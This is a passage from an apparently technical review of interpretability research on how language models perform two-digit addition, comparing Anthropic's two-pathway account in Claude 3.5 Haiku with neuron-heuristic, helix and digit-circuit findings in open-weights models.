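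The model could use a size estimate in addition as it uses the line count, automatically and while unable to describe it. But the line-count experiment also suggests that a direct question can enable the model to report such information. In that case, the carrying exchange would show only that asking "how did you get that?" didn't enable the model to report the size estimate.

The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4+17)×2+7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 became prominent among the verbalizable patterns before the answer, 49. But these are complete results, and the two-pathway account of 36+59 has no complete intermediate result. The basic method detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could miss "near 92" or "ends in 5".

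Researchers with access to a model could look for 15, which the carrying explanation mentions, just before the model answers 95. Finding it would suggest that the model had worked out the full sum of 6+9 and not only its last digit, but failing to find it would mean little. Researchers who swapped number words in other tasks found that the answers often didn't change as expected. They suggest that models may handle small numbers outside the verbalizable patterns or represent them in a different form. They also tested only newer Claude models, not Claude 3.5 Haiku.

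Training can improve self-reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training enabled models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts they hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. Lindsey also reviews a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The model could then report those weights without seeing its own choices, and further training made its reports more accurate.

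Training a model to describe its addition would be harder to evaluate. If the model uses the same method for every two-digit sum, it can learn one correct sentence about estimates and last digits and repeat it without using information about its internal activity. A convincing test would need problems on which the model's method varies, and researchers would have to check each explanation against the computation that produced that answer.

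## Do models with open weights add in the same way?

Outside researchers can't look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have studied addition in open-weights models, whose internal activity they can record and change.

As with tests of newer Claude models, finding the same method in open-weights models would only mildly support Anthropic's account, and a different method wouldn't refute it. But most of these researchers worked without a transcoder, on models from other organisations, so agreement would also make it less likely that the split between size and last digit is an artifact of Anthropic's tool.

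Anthropic's own comparison is weaker evidence because the same team studied both models with the same method. Ameisen and colleagues found addition features in their 18-layer research model that were similar to Haiku's but less precise. Part of that difference could come from the transcoders, since the 18-layer model's had a third as many features as Haiku's.

### Rules in individual neurons

Five months before Anthropic's account, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) published its closest forerunner, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226-68=", without giving any of the models extra training in arithmetic.

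They began with activation patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity on a different sum and measures how much the answer changes. Only a few attention heads had much effect. Each copied information about a number or the operator to the last token, where the middle and late MLP layers produced the answer. Attention heads and MLP layers have the same roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

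The researchers then found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on each operation. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, in the kind of plot that Anthropic later adapted for its features. Many neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

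Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the correct answer gets the highest score because it fits more of the rules than other answers do.

Two of their figures are less strict than they look. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule predicts. They also report that the circuit of attention heads and MLP layers has a faithfulness of 0.96 out of 1, averaged over the four operations. This measure uses the correct answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring answer, so it can stay close to 1 even when a wrong answer scores slightly higher. The 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit alone would get 96% of sums right.

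Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with this work. They match their add-function features to the neurons with rules about a single number, and their sum features to those with rules about the result. Two teams using different tools on different models found both rules about rough size and rules about remainders, which is good evidence that the split isn't a product of the transcoder. But Ameisen and colleagues present lookup-table features, such as _6 + _9, as an additional type, so the agreement doesn't extend to them.

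### Numbers as positions on circles

Other researchers started from how models represent numbers, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Zhou's team had trained the model further on arithmetic, and argue that repeating components are only part of a more complex mechanism.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same structure in three models without extra training. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. They propose that a model represents a number a as

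helix(a) = C · [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

The brackets hold nine values. The first grows steadily with the number, and the other eight give the number's position on the four circles. The matrix C translates the nine values into the model's internal activity.

They call the method of adding these representations the "Clock" algorithm because it amounts to turning a dial. On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 ends in 6, so it is at 216 degrees, and 59 ends in 9, so it is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The full turn drops out, just as the 1 of 15 does in Anthropic's last-digit pathway. The remaining 180 degrees is five steps, so the last digit is 5. On the circle of 100, where each step is 3.6 degrees, the same procedure gives 95.

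To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum such as a′+b, replaced the model's activity for a′ with a reconstruction of its activity for a, and measured how much this raised the score of a+b:

| Reconstruction of the first number | Rise in the score of the correct answer | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual activity | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
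| Circles without the steady component | 6.83 | 82% |
| Best general-purpose summary (PCA) | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than a general-purpose summary, even though the summary was built from the directions that best described the data. As a control, the researchers fitted a helix to numbers in shuffled order, and it had no causal effect. Removing the helix from the model's activity reduced performance about as much as removing all the activity at that point.

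The evidence is weaker for the addition itself. In GPT-J, the MLP layers from 14 to 18 appear to turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a+b, and later layers convert that into an answer. The researchers suspect that the model uses the identity

cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of the sums wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy is much closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku's, the helix for a+b had less influence on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be because Llama's gated MLPs multiply two quantities together, and they accept that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once.

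### How circles could produce a lookup table

Lookup tables and circles sound like rival accounts, but a network that represents numbers on circles could easily contain lookup-table neurons.

In GPT-J, the neurons that build the helix for the sum take most of their input from the helices for the two separate numbers. Suppose one of these neurons responds equally to the circles of 2, 5 and 10, and is tuned to a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9. If a number's last digit is d steps from the one the neuron is tuned to, that number contributes

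w(d) = cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10)

Each number contributes 3 to the neuron's input when its last digit matches and at most 0.5 when it doesn't. The total input is therefore 6 when the last digits are 6 and 9, as in 36+59, and at most 3.5 for any other pair. With a threshold of 5, the neuron would be active on exactly the 100 sums in the _6 + _9 grid.

This neuron is hypothetical, but it shows that the two descriptions can be compatible. One hundred such neurons, one for each ordered pair of last digits, could each write the position of their pair's sum onto the circle of 10. Together, they would carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, at least for the last digit.

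A model could also do this step with fewer neurons that each respond to many digit pairs, as long as their combined output is correct. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention research on very small networks that do modular addition (adding around a circle, as on a clock) this way, with neurons that together approximate an integral. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works like that, the _6 + _9 feature could be an artifact of the tool.

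Some of Anthropic's own researchers take this possibility seriously. In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. Their example is addition, where graphs show lookup-table features but Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. They also write that a pattern such as a helix is often visible only when researchers compare many sums, not in the graph of a single sum.

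The helix may also be incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues say that some of their important features resemble the neurons in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, but that repeating waves don't describe others, such as 9_ and 95_. They consider this consistent with some error in the helix approximation, and they leave open which representation the model's various strategies use.

Both accounts therefore describe models as combining size with remainders. Neither shows whether the network contains anything as narrow as _6 + _9. Researchers could test this directly by looking in an open model for neurons that are active on a grid of separate points. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B don't answer the question, because they write the result and any lookup table would probably come before them.

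### Separate digits or a rough size?

Anthropic's account treats the tens digit as part of a sum's size. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue instead that models use a separate group of MLP neurons for each digit of the answer. They describe Anthropic's two pathways as an earlier finding but don't test the two accounts against each other.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B on sums of three-digit numbers with no carries. Each sum came after one solved example. To find the neurons for a column, they measured how well each neuron's activity distinguished between pairs of digits in that column. A neuron scores highly for the ones column if it responds similarly to 157+431 and 237+361, which both have 7+1 in that column, and differently to sums with other pairs of ones digits.

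They then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. For example, 347+231 is 578 and 261+512 is 773. Copying only the ones neurons from the second sum into the first should change 578 to 573. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the predicted one across 200 pairs of sums:

| Model | Ones neurons | Tens neurons | Hundreds neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
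| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results show that the digits are at least partly separable inside the models. The percentages are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried seven cut-offs for including a neuron and report the best one for each group. The groups are also very large, with 60.3% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. Many of these neurons may not matter, because a neuron can vary with the digits in a column without having much effect on the answer.

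Much of the apparent conflict between digit circuits and a size estimate comes from how the neurons are described. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the hundreds group that is active when the result is between 900 and 999. It could equally be described as detecting a hundreds digit of 9 or a sum somewhere near 950. From a small, informal look at the highest-scoring neurons, Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics in the earlier study are fragments of digit circuits. Someone who starts from Anthropic's account could instead describe the hundreds group as a broad size estimate and the tens group as a finer one.

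The two accounts predict different sums when the new last digit is far from the old one. If the original sum is 571 and the copied ones neurons indicate a 9, separate digit circuits would give 579, while the nearest-number rule would give 569. The 573 in the researchers' own example doesn't distinguish the accounts, because 573 and 583 are both 5 away from 578.

Their published figures can't settle this, because they track only the eight answers that mix digits from the two sums. When the researchers changed the ones neurons in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost about 79 percentage points of probability on average, and the other seven combinations gained about 49. The remaining 30 points went to answers outside the eight, which could include some like 569. The researchers could easily test this with data they already have, by sorting those answers by their distance from the original sum.

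In a more informative experiment on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied ones neurons from sums with a carry, such as 347+415, into sums without one, such as 347+231. The copied last digit is 2, so the answer could become 572, with the tens digit unchanged, or 582, if the carry was copied too. Answers without the carry gained much more probability.

This result counts against the idea that the ones neurons pass a carry to the tens, as in schoolbook addition, and on this point it agrees with Anthropic's circuit. But the nearest-number rule would choose 582 in this example, because 582 is 4 away from 578 and 572 is 6 away. The result therefore favours the idea that the model handles the digits separately over that rule, at least in this model. It isn't decisive, because the researchers averaged over 200 pairs of sums, and in some of those the rule would also leave the tens digit unchanged.

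### When the answer appears

Several of these studies used a version of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, so their results can be put in order:

| Observation at the last token before the answer | Layer | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the two numbers arrives | 15–16 | Baeumel and colleagues |
| A probe can start to read the whole answer accurately | 16 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Changing the digit neurons changes the answer | 15–24 | Baeumel and colleagues |
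| Probes detect carries almost perfectly | 19 | *Addition in Four Movements* |
| The correct answer first becomes the model's top choice | 23–31 | *Addition in Four Movements* |
| Separate probes read each digit of the answer reliably | After 28 | *Addition in Four Movements* |

*Addition in Four Movements*, which used the instruction-trained version of the model, divides addition into four stages. The model first represents the form of the sum, then the core calculation, then the digits of the result, and finally the answer token. For the first stage, probes could detect by about layer 14 whether the first number was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second, even for four-digit numbers. To find the last stage, the study used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to each layer, and checked which answer ranked highest. In 45.4% of 1,000 sums, the correct answer first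 ranked highest at layer 30.

The late appearance of separate digits seems to conflict with the results of Baeumel and colleagues, who could change individual digits from layer 15. The difference may come from the probes' tasks. The study's probes for the sum chose among totals in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies. They succeeded by layer 19, so information about the last digit is available by then, but its form may depend on the rest of the number until much later.

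Nikankin and colleagues could read the complete answer with a probe halfway through their model, while Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features for a complete answer until the last layers of theirs. These results may be compatible, because a probe can learn to combine "ends in 5" and "near 92" and output 95 before the model does.

For the same reason, the four stages can't show which method the model uses. A model could pass through all four stages whether it used two pathways, a helix or separate digit circuits. The study measured what probes could read at each layer and didn't change the model's activity to see whether the answer depended on it.

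### Has anyone traced addition in an open model?

A more direct check would be to draw an attribution graph of 36+59 in an open model and look for lookup-table features. Outsiders can now do this with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free library that produces the graphs and runs interventions on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Smaller models run on Google's free Colab service, and users can trace Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B on the Neuronpedia website without programming.

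Hanna and colleagues used the library to reproduce Anthropic's Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. The swap required a strong intervention, in which they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their normal value.

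But none of the publications on these tools shows a graph of two-digit addition in an open model. Hanna and colleagues' other worked example is about switching from Spanish to English. Lindsey and colleagues' joint report says that graphs of addition contain lookup-table features, but it doesn't name a model and may be referring to Anthropic's own result. By the time of that report, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, so someone may well have traced a sum there without publishing an analysis.

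Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used the newest of these tools, *CLT-Forge*, to train a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Their example graph shows GPT-2 completing the sentence 'The opposite of "large" is'. They describe published uses of cross-layer transcoders as limited and give two examples, a study of several languages and Goodfire's study of how GPT-2 determines that one number is greater than another.

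Goodfire's study is the closest to a replication on arithmetic. It is useful because researchers had already worked out GPT-2's mechanism with other methods. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. According to Lindsey and colleagues' joint report, some of the transcoder's features were very narrow. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

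The joint report attributes the narrow features to the way sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. The _6 + _9 feature may have the same origin, since a feature for one pair of digits is narrow in the same way. If someone traced 36+59 in an open model and found lookup-table features, they would have reproduced Anthropic's observation, but possibly also an artefact of the transcoders. They would still need to look for the table in the model's own neurons.

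Llama-3.2-1B suits such a test better than Gemma-2 2B. Gemma 2 models write numbers one digit at a time, so a Neuronpedia graph for Gemma-2 2B would show how the model chooses the 9 of 95, but not how it combines the 9 and the 5. Llama 3 models write numbers of up to three digits as one token. However, Draye and colleagues' transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B has about a million features, a small fraction of the number in Claude 3.5 Haiku's. If a graph from it showed no _6 + _9 feature, the transcoder might just be too small to separate one digit pair from another.

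### How much carries over to Claude 3.5 Haiku

The way a model divides numbers into tokens can change the circuit it uses to add them. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their search on Gemma 2 9B, which writes answers one digit at a time and adds three-digit numbers about as accurately as their other models. They found that, before Gemma writes the hundreds digit, it has a large hundreds group, a tens group that shrinks sharply after a few layers, and no ones group. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes three-digit answers as single tokens, so it can't leave the ones digit until later. Llama, GPT-J and Pythia also write these answers as single tokens, so the studies of those models are more relevant to Haiku than the Gemma results.

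Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes could learn different algorithms. In Baeumel and colleagues' experiments, the predicted changes were about half as common in Llama 3 70B as in Llama 3 8B, although both models got all the test sums right. The larger model may spread the calculation over more components, or the method may be worse at finding the relevant components in it.

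The design of the MLP layers also differs between models. GPT-J's neurons add up their inputs and apply a simple function, which is close to how Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons. Llama's neurons are gated, so the parallelogram constraint need not apply to them and a lookup table is less necessary. Llama is therefore the closest open model to Claude 3.5 Haiku in accuracy but a poor match in MLP design, which matters most for _6 + _9.

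Training can change how a model adds even when the design is identical, as it did in the copy that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open models all learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which is a reason to expect some similarity. But the text differed, and most of the open models in these studies were not trained further as assistants.
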